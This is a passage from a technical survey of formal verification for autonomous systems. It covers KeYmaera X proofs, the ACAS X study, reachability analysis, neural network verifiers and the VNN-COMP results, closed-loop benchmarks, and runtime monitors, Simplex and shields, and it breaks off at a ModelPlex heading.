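KeYmaera X, the current theorem prover for dL, handles the controller's options separately. For braking, it can check how fast the left-hand side changes, a technique known as a *differential invariant*, without needing a formula for the car's position at each moment. When v′ = −B, the rate of change of p + v²/2B is v + 2v(−B)/2B = v − v = 0. The car's position advances as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so the sum stays constant and cannot pass S. When the car accelerates, the sum grows at rate v(1 + A/B). Over ε seconds, it grows by (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), which is the extra room that *safe* requires.

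The car's equations are easy to solve, so the technique saves little work here. It helps more on curves, where exact positions involve sines and cosines and the resulting arithmetic is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Mitsch and colleagues avoided this arithmetic by proving that a turning robot stays inside a square around its previous position, whose sides are no further from that position than the distance the robot has driven. This bound lets them complete the proof, but it makes the robot somewhat more cautious than it needs to be.

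After these steps, only inequalities between real numbers remain. A computer can always decide them in principle, though the time needed can grow extremely fast. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that dL can prove every true invariant of a differential equation that real arithmetic can express, and disprove every false one. Someone still has to find a useful invariant, although the software can often suggest one. Failed proofs can also reveal missing conditions. When Quesel and colleagues left out the condition for accelerating, the unfinished proof contained a formula almost identical to the missing braking condition.

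Every proof in KeYmaera X has to pass through a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, so a mistake elsewhere in the prover cannot make a false theorem pass. However, the prover sends the final arithmetic to other programs, Mathematica or Z3. Platzer describes a way to check their answers, but it works in practice only for problems of medium difficulty. Such caution is reasonable, since *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) notes that earlier versions of many of the techniques it uses turned out to be unsound.

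Event-B is another method based on invariants. A model consists of variables and events, and each event has a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the event can happen. The engineer proves that every event preserves the invariant. In an example from *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022), the invariant is that obstacles stay at least 5 metres from the robot. Event-B also supports *refinement*, in which engineers begin with a simple model and add detail in stages. As *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains, the guard of a detailed event must be stronger than that of the event it refines. If the simple model lets a vehicle accelerate only with at least 17.35 metres to spare, the detailed model could require 20 metres but not 15.

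Hybrid Event-B extends Event-B, in which variables change in discrete steps, by also letting them change continuously. A paper by Richard Banach in the *Proceedings Sixth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck and Xu, 2024) applies a multi-machine version of Hybrid Event-B to the safety properties of autonomous systems.

Proofs take a lot of work, so it makes sense to simulate a hybrid program first. At the same workshop, Pedro Mendes and colleagues presented a paper on simulating and visualising such programs. The *Proceedings Seventh International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Schwammberger and Xu, 2025) contain a paper by Reydel Arrieta and others on analysing many simulations in the tool Lince. Simulating the car with several braking rates would quickly expose the problem at 3 m/s², but only if somebody included a rate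 that low.

### The ACAS X study

Engineers have also used dL on ACAS X, an industrial system not designed with proof in mind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to succeed the collision avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X gives pilots vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses them mainly by using a huge table of scores, which an optimisation program calculated by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the version of the table known as run 13, with FAA funding.

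The table was too large to verify directly, so the team began with a model of two aircraft. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft, the intruder, flew straight at constant speed, and the aircraft with ACAS X did not turn. Its pilot began to obey each advisory within 5 seconds, or within 3 if the advisory strengthened an earlier one. The team assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and velocities. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of situations in which obeying the advisory would prevent a collision, and proved these regions correct in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

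A computer then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points in the table. The comparison covered 16 advisories and "clear of conflict", which requires no action, but left out a newer advisory for encounters with several aircraft. A point was a counterexample if the table's advice fell outside its safe region but another advisory would have been safe. There were 15.16 billion counterexamples (2.3 per cent of the points) when the pilot took 3 seconds to react, and 15.64 billion (2.4 per cent) when the pilot reacted at once. Some of the remaining points were also unsafe, because no advisory met the safety condition there.

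In one counterexample, the aircraft with ACAS X was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it was descending at the same rate. Without any advice, they would have passed each other's altitude well before they met. The table's advice was "do not climb", which made the first aircraft level off and put it on course for a collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers then worked to improve those estimates.

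Many of the other counterexamples were less alarming because the model assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for a follow-up advisory, which reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The team turned some of the counterexamples into test encounters for the developers. The developers' own simulations had already found one of the "do not climb" faults.

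In his invited talk at FMAS 2025, Platzer listed ACAS X among the applications that dL had helped to verify. The proofs show that the safe regions are correct within the model. Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison of these regions with the ACAS X table as a thorough test and not a verification, because they did not check the values that ACAS X interpolates between grid points.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions and reduced the proof effort. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game, so that the intruder can make its own decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and presents a method that automatically generates directly checkable formulas for safe regions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions*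 (2026) uses the original theorem as a case study in transferring a proof from one version of a model to another.

### Reachability analysis and barrier certificates

A dL proof can cover every speed and an unlimited period, but it may need an expert to guide it. *Reachability analysis* is more automatic. The software starts with a set of possible states, such as all those in which a car is within 0.2 metres of its estimated position and moving at between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s. It computes a set that contains every state the car could be in a moment later, and repeats this until the end of a chosen period. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the software uses simpler shapes that contain them, called *over-approximations*. If none of these overlaps the unsafe region, the car is safe for that period.

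If this car brakes at between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², it stops between 9.2 and 10.8 metres ahead, so it cannot hit a wall 11 metres away. But if the shapes the software uses to enclose the car's possible positions extend to 11.3 metres, it will report a possible collision. Smaller time steps may remove the false alarm but require more computation.

Quesel and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide safety for every hybrid system, so each tool involves a compromise. At the time of their 2015 survey, Uppaal handled models whose only continuous quantities were clocks, for which the search always finishes. SpaceEx accepted linear equations but might run forever, and Flow* accepted nonlinear equations but searched only up to a fixed time and number of jumps. Reachability tools also usually need numerical ranges, so a result for a car at 10 m/s does not establish that the same car is safe at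 30 m/s. These tools are useful when nobody has a good invariant, which is common when a neural network controls the motion.

A *barrier certificate* proves safety without computing the system's future states. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or less in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. The system can therefore never reach an unsafe state. For the braking car, h = p + v²/2B − S is a barrier certificate, and h ≤ 0 is the invariant from the KeYmaera X proof. If B is 5 in the model but the real brakes deliver only 3, h increases at rate v − 3v/5 = 0.4v, so it is no longer a certificate.

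Finding a suitable function is the difficult part. Software typically fixes a form, such as polynomials up to degree four, and searches for coefficients that work. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe or the form may be too simple, and it is impossible to tell which from the failure alone. The search often uses rounded numbers, so the result also needs an exact check. Daniel Kröning described a similar approach for software and hardware in an invited talk at FMAS 2024. His team trains a neural network to act as a certificate, using random runs of the system, and then checks it symbolically. According to his abstract in the 2024 proceedings, checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one.

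A barrier certificate proves only safety. To make a system reach its goal as well, control engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, which decreases as the system approaches the goal and is lowest there. A *control Lyapunov-barrier function* combines the two ideas. It is high at obstacles and low at the goal, and in every other state the controller has some action that lowers it. Marlow Fawn and Matthias Scheutz's FMAS 2025 paper combines a harmonic version of this function with action policies that are unsafe on their own. A harmonic function has no dips in the interior of its region, so a robot that follows it downhill will not get stuck in one before reaching the goal. The robot still needs motors and brakes strong enough to carry out the required actions.

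## Verifying neural networks, alone and in a control loop

The car's controller in the last section fit on one line, and a prover could check its options one at a time. A learned controller is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, which nobody can read as rules. But the network is still an exact arithmetic formula, so software can prove properties of it.

The standard verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier must either show that f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X or return a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. For a network that controls a car's brakes, X might contain every combination of a gap below 10 metres and a speed above 5 m/s, and Y every output that applies the brakes.

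### Local robustness

Gaps and speeds are easy to put into a set, but photographs of pedestrians are not. For image classifiers, researchers therefore usually prove *local robustness*, the narrow guarantee from the first section. The network has to give a chosen photograph x* and every nearby image x the same label, where "nearby" means

|xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Image files usually store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move up or down by at most one step. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a common test collection, has 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 values. Even counting only whole steps, the region around it contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images. That is far too many to test, and a person could hardly tell any of them from the original.

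The guarantee covers only images within that region. If the camera turns and the image shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along sharp outlines change by much more than 1/255, so the guarantee no longer applies. A robust network may also be wrong throughout the region, for example by labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Some researchers define the region by a physical change instead. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the MetaRoom benchmark, in which a classifier of indoor objects must give the same label while the camera moves. This is closer to what a robot encounters, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

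Training a network to be robust over larger regions makes it less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network in the same report, trained to be robust at ε = 2/255, labels 83.5 per cent of test photographs correctly, and a verifier proved it both correct and robust on 66.0 per cent. When the same design is trained and verified at ε = 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The proved share is only a lower limit, because some proofs run out of time. A wider version of the 2/255 network has a proved share of 60.3 per cent, but the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 14.3 per cent. The wider network's true share could therefore be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, so these results don't show which of the two networks is more robust.

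Local robustness is most useful when small disturbances, such as sensor noise, are the main concern. The FMAS 2025 proceedings edited by Luckcuck and colleagues include a study by Delphine Longuet and three others on verifying the local robustness of a classification algorithm for use in space. In such work, engineers can base ε on the noise they expect from the instruments. The verification would still not cover inputs unlike any of the chosen examples.

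### A network with two neurons

A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is |x| written another way, so y is never more than 1. A verifier has to work that out from the formula.

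The quickest method is *interval arithmetic*, which gives each neuron a range. Suppose y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Then −x also lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove, say, that y ≤ 1.5, because the method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x and so cannot both equal 1.

*Linear relaxation* keeps x in the calculation. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints:

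ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In this example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The verifier adds the two inequalities, which cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1.

*Splitting* gives the same answer by considering two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first is zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Relaxation isn't always exact. For example, y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) on the same range has a maximum of ½, at x = ½. Suppose the verifier has to prove y ≤ 0.6. Because the second ReLU is subtracted, the verifier needs a lower bound on it, and any line α(x − ½) with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Choosing α = 0 gives y ≤ 1, α = 1 gives y ≤ 3, and the best choice, α = ¼, gives y ≤ ¾. This bound is still above 0.6, so the verifier splits on the sign of x. When x ≤ 0, both neurons are zero, so y = 0. When x ≥ 0, the first neuron is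 simply x, and α = ½ gives y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

### The main methods

The last calculation is a small case of *branch-and-bound*. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and tries again on each part. α,β-CROWN, the winner of recent competitions, works this way. It computes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, a technique called *bound propagation*, and improves slopes such as α by gradient ascent, much like the gradient descent used to train networks. Graphics processors can run these steps for many subproblems at once.

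Verification is hard because it can require many splits. A ReLU is *undecided* if its input can be either positive or negative within X. Splitting on one undecided ReLU creates two subproblems, and each may need a split on the next. Ten undecided ReLUs can therefore lead to 1,024 cases, and 300 can lead to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds avoid most of this work by settling many neurons without a split, as happened to the second neuron when x was negative. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe a program, Relusplitter, that turns a network into one with exactly the same outputs but more undecided neurons, which makes the proof harder.

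When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split their ranges instead. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives only 32 pieces, but doing the same to the 3,072 values of a small photograph would give far too many to check. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks.

An older approach is *constraint solving*. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others presented in 2017, treats the network as a set of linear equations plus one condition for each ReLU. It looks for a counterexample by first solving the equations, letting some ReLU conditions fail, and then repairing these one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only if repairs keep failing. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron signs is impossible,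 it records the conflict so that it never explores that combination again.

*Mixed-integer programming* hands the problem to a general optimisation program. For each undecided neuron h = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, the engineer adds a switch d that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. If d could take any value in between, the constraints would reduce to the linear relaxation above. The method is exact, but it is slow when there are many switches, and α,β-CROWN uses it only for smaller networks.

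### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft related to the ACAS X system in the last section. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Researchers had trained 45 neural networks to replace its large table of scores. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five advisories, of which the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

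The benchmark has ten properties. One is that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original work, solving them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

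These properties are more informative than local robustness because they cover whole ranges of encounters and describe behaviour that a pilot would recognise. However, each property concerns a single decision, so a network could satisfy all ten and still guide an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually permissible turns.

### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. There is no penalty for running out of time. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and the entrants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track.

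The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The table lists Vibecheck and the tools that competed in both years. The 2025 figures are from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The problems changed between the years, so a higher number does not necessarily mean that a tool improved.

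| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Counted wrong, 2025 | Counted wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 3,108 | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 | 5 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 1,991 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 | 2 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 1,378 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 559 | 55 | 2 |

A verifier may succeed less than 94 per cent of the time on an engineer's own network, because people who propose benchmarks choose networks and time limits that give the tools a reasonable chance. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks. Some problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551.

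The smallest network has about 100 weights, and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, which also depends on the input region. Some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change.

The wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's 94 are not necessarily false proofs. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox, by contrast, samples the network's outputs and declares a property proved if it finds no violation in the samples or in a search around them, a method its own developer calls unsound.

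In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and PyRAT's from none to two. These extra errors are debatable, because a verifier may correctly prove the exact property while another tool finds an input that counts as a violation only under the tolerance.

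Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within X. If its output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, and the organisers do not penalise a tool that claimed a proof, so two contradictory answers can both earn full marks. That is sensible for a contest, but an engineer who relies on a proof for a real network has to settle which arithmetic the deployed computer will use, the problem that Szász and colleagues identified.

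Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A mistake that every tool shares would go unnoticed. Some benchmarks therefore use problems with known answers. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and SAT ReLU consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, built more problems of this kind and found several tolerance faults and a programming bug in widely used verifiers. Vibecheck's clean record is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that it is sound. Tools already supply counterexamples that a separate program can check, and the organisers eventually want them to do the same with proofs.

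### Networks inside a control loop

A neural network controlling a robot repeatedly takes in the state and outputs an action, which helps determine the next state. To verify the whole loop, software alternates between bounding the network's output and using reachability analysis to enclose the resulting motion. Any overestimate in one step becomes part of the starting set for the next.

Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step a network moves it back by about half that distance. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre will be within about a millimetre after ten steps. But interval arithmetic, given x between −1 and 1 and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, puts the next position anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends 58 metres to either side.

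Like the calculation for the network with two neurons, this one treats related quantities as independent, here the position and the correction. A better tool would record that the correction is x/2, give or take 5 centimetres. The next position is then within 5 centimetres of x/2, and the range shrinks towards 10 centimetres instead of growing. With real motion, some growth usually remains. In one benchmark, a controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. If each step widened the set by 2 per cent, it would end up about 20,000 times as wide.

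That benchmark comes from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. In its category for neural controllers, tools are timed as they try to prove or refute properties of the complete loop, such as staying in a safe area or reaching a goal in time. The organisers do not rank the entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results for four tools and 12 benchmarks.

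In the easiest example, a car with a five-layer controller follows another car that suddenly slows down. It has to keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus what it covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 m/s. All four tools proved that it does so for the next 5 seconds, each in less than 4 seconds of computation.

A small quadrotor drone with twelve state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons was harder to verify. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone settles at the right height. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

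Training can make a neural network easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, the organisers compared an ordinary controller, trained on single points, with one trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

In two other benchmarks, the result depended on how the system was modelled. In one, a network has to swing a pendulum towards the upright position. Three tools proved that the network succeeds when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modelled a controller that reacts continuously and found that the same network fails.

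The other benchmark is VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks based on ACAS X. An aircraft descending from about 130 feet above an intruder must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for a descent of 19.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, the separation holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations but fails if the pilot always chooses the worst, and at 25.5 it fails in both cases.

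Progress on closed loops has been slower than on single networks. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons, and the results are almost the same as in 2025, apart from some gains in speed. No tool has solved a benchmark in which a spacecraft must limit its speed according to its distance from another. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but the set of states CORA computes grows too large to prove it, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. For the pole on the cart, CORA succeeded only with a starting set 40 per cent as wide in each dimension as the original.

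Cameras make the loop harder to verify, because the proof must cover the images the network could receive from each position. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for an aircraft moving along a taxiway, handles this by joining the controller to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network's only inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover an unexpected vehicle on the taxiway unless the generator can produce images of one.

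Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that combines several of these problems. The low-cost robot, from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, follows a pipe or cable on the seabed while avoiding obstacles. It has no satellite navigation, currents push it off course, and it senses its surroundings by sonar. Researchers verified aspects of the closed loop and the networks that label the parts of each sonar image. They also used simulations to check their models and ran reachability analysis during operation to account for uncertainty about the environment. The system is more realistic than the competition benchmarks, but the team did not produce one proof covering the whole mission. For example, a robustness result for a sonar network does not establish that the vehicle can recognise a pipe half buried in silt.

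### Neural certificates

Methods that follow the system through time accumulate error. A barrier certificate avoids this because the verifier has to examine only one step from each state. When the certificate is a trained network, as in the work by Kröning's team, it is called a *neural certificate*.

For the vehicle in its lane, suppose that being 1.5 metres or more from the centre is unsafe. A possible certificate is

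h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1,

which is the first two-neuron network with 1 subtracted. It is zero or less at every starting position, up to 1 metre from the centre, and positive at every unsafe one. The remaining condition is that the vehicle never moves from a state with h ≤ 0 to one with h > 0. This is slightly weaker than requiring h never to increase, but it is enough. From any position within 1 metre, the next is at most 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 metres from the centre, where h is −0.45 or less. The vehicle therefore stays safe forever, not just for ten steps.

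A program trains the certificate on sample states, and a verifier then searches all states for one that breaks a condition. If the verifier finds one, the program adds it to the training data and retrains the certificate. Users don't have to trust the training, because a badly trained certificate fails the check. The verifier can treat the controller, the motion and the certificate as one large network, so the tools from VNN-COMP apply directly.

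The check covers the entire state space, which has so far limited the method to small systems. In the competition's main benchmark of this kind, *cersyve*, the systems have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have at most about 4,000 weights. Another benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, replaces the equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so that the tools can handle the problem. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the equations still requires a bound on the difference between the two.

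Combining such results with proofs from a general theorem prover could show, for example, that a verified network meets the assumptions of a larger proof about a car. Daggitt (2026) explains why this is awkward. Even small networks can have tens of millions of weights, and writing one down in an interactive prover may crash it. The prover would also need definitions for the network's operations, and PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has more than 3,500 types.

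### Large vision and language models

The networks that attract most public attention are far too large for these methods. VNN-COMP includes vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, but the α,β-CROWN team made them unusually small. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and label only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. VGG-16, designed in 2014, is much larger, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

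The competition's only language benchmark, safeNLP, tests verifiers on a classifier with about 4,000 weights. One version detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point in space. Each test uses the smallest box that contains the points for a set of generated rewordings of one sentence, and the verifier's task is to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Such a classifier could be useful as a filter in front of a chatbot, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may land outside the box.

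Some researchers are trying to extend bound propagation to large GPT models, as in the NeuralSAT team's *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite. Others accept weaker guarantees. For larger networks, for instance, NNV can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a guarantee about most inputs rather than every input.

Even a much faster verifier would need a specification. A limit on changes to pixel values is a reasonable, if narrow, definition of "the same picture". For text, nobody has a comparable formula for "the same question" or "a harmless answer", and adding or removing one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

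## Monitors and safety overrides at run time

Nobody can prove in advance that a camera will recognise every pedestrian. But engineers can use runtime verification to check a robot's behaviour against a specification while it is running, and override it if necessary. Overriding is harder than checking because it has to happen before any harm is done.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor must evaluate a formula about an infinite run using only the events observed so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. The formula is *satisfied* if it will hold however the run continues, *violated* if no continuation can make it hold, and *not yet known* otherwise.

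Suppose a robot must not move until it has finished a self-test. The temporal logic formula for this rule is ¬moving U tested. Software translates the formula and its negation into two finite-state machines, each of which accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy its formula. It then removes every state from which no accepted run can continue. At run time, the monitor feeds every event to both machines. If the robot moves before finishing the test, the machine for the formula has no next state, and the verdict is "violated". If the test finishes first, the same happens to the machine for the negation, and the verdict is "satisfied". As long as both machines have a next state, the verdict is "not yet known".

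In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential step by tracking the set of states each machine could be in, instead of building one large machine beforehand. Many useful monitors are still tiny. A counter is enough to check that the robot stops within five ticks of a person coming near. It starts when a person is near and the robot is moving, returns to zero when the robot stops, and signals a violation if it reaches five with the robot still moving. This monitor can never return "satisfied", because another person could always approach later.

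For some formulas, a monitor can never reach a final verdict of true or false. One example is GFp, which could mean that the robot keeps returning to its dock forever. Any finite record could be followed by endless visits or by none. The untimed stopping requirement, G(near → F stopped), has the same problem, but adding a deadline fixes it.

A formula is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would show whether it is true or false. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) shows that all safety properties are monitorable, as are all properties that a finite run can confirm, such as "the robot eventually reaches the bay", and some properties that are neither. But a monitorable formula may still never receive a verdict, for example if the robot never reaches the bay.

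### Why a correct alarm can be too late

The robot must stop within half a second, G(near → F[0,0.5] stopped), and its brakes take 0.4 seconds to stop it.

| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | A person comes within 2 metres | Not yet known |
| 0.4 s | Last moment to start braking | Not yet known |
| 0.5 s | The robot starts braking | Not yet known |
| 0.8 s | The deadline arrives and the robot is still moving | Violated |
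| 0.9 s | The robot stops | Violated |

The monitor is correct and reports the violation as soon as the events alone establish it. By then it is too late to prevent the violation, and stopping at 0.9 seconds does not change the verdict. The alarm may still help to warn an operator or find the fault afterwards.

A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the robot, because the model rules out some continuations. With the braking time included, the verdict becomes "violated" just after 0.4 seconds, when the robot can no longer stop in time. An override has to act earlier, while the verdict is still "not yet known" and some action can still allow the robot to meet the requirement. In this run, it has to apply the brakes by 0.4 seconds.

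Enforcement therefore needs a prediction, which can be wrong. If worn brakes take 0.6 seconds to stop the robot, braking at 0.4 seconds is not enough. Bollig shows that no monitor can detect a fault if faulty and healthy runs produce the same observations. Worn brakes are such a fault until the robot uses them.

### Simplex

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. At each step, a third component works out whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the capable one stayed in charge until the next check. If not, the simple controller takes over.

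The car from the section on physical motion, for example, has to stop before a line. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and its software makes a decision every half second. A neural network could drive it, with a verified program that only brakes. At 10 m/s, the car needs 17.35 metres to stop if the network accelerates until the next check. The network therefore keeps control with 20 metres left, but the program brakes with 17 metres left. The proof assumes nothing about the network except the limit on acceleration, so it holds however badly the network is trained. Designers usually require some extra room before returning control to the network, so that the car does not switch back and forth between the two every half second.

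Engineers still have to trust the braking program, the switching rule, the sensors, the brakes and the computer's timing. The design fails if a fault such as a loss of power disables both controllers at once. Simplex is meant to switch before the last safe action disappears, but a sudden event can leave no safe action. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and needs 10 metres to stop when a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. The simple controller brakes, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. The proof does not cover this case, so designers can at best choose the least harmful response in advance.

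### Shields

A shield checks individual actions, which suits agents that learn by trial and error. Before the agent starts, software analyses a simplified model of its world with a finite number of states. It marks every state in which the agent has crashed. Then it marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until no more qualify. From any unmarked state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it among the unmarked states, whatever its surroundings do within the model. At run time, the shield lets such actions through and replaces any others.

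Suppose a robot is moving along a corridor divided into squares. At each step it can raise its speed by one square per step, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then it moves at the new speed. It is travelling at speed 2, with five free squares before a wall. If it speeds up, it moves three squares and has two left. Even if it then slows down at every step, it moves two more squares and hits the wall on the step after. The shield therefore blocks speeding up, although a check that looked only one step ahead would allow it. Keeping the same speed is safe, because it leaves three squares and the robot needs only one to stop.

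Engineers don't have to prove anything about the agent itself, and a shield can also protect it during training. They still have to trust the simplified model, the software that analysed it, and the sensors that determine the robot's current state. If the starting state is marked, no shield can guarantee safety. A robot can also enter a marked state if a person moves faster than the model allows. The shield then has no safe action to substitute, so designers need to specify a default, such as braking as hard as possible.

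Shields also appear in the 2024 FMAS proceedings, edited by Luckcuck and Xu, where a paper by Jan Gruteser and three others combines them with formal models to validate AI-based train systems.

### ModelPlex

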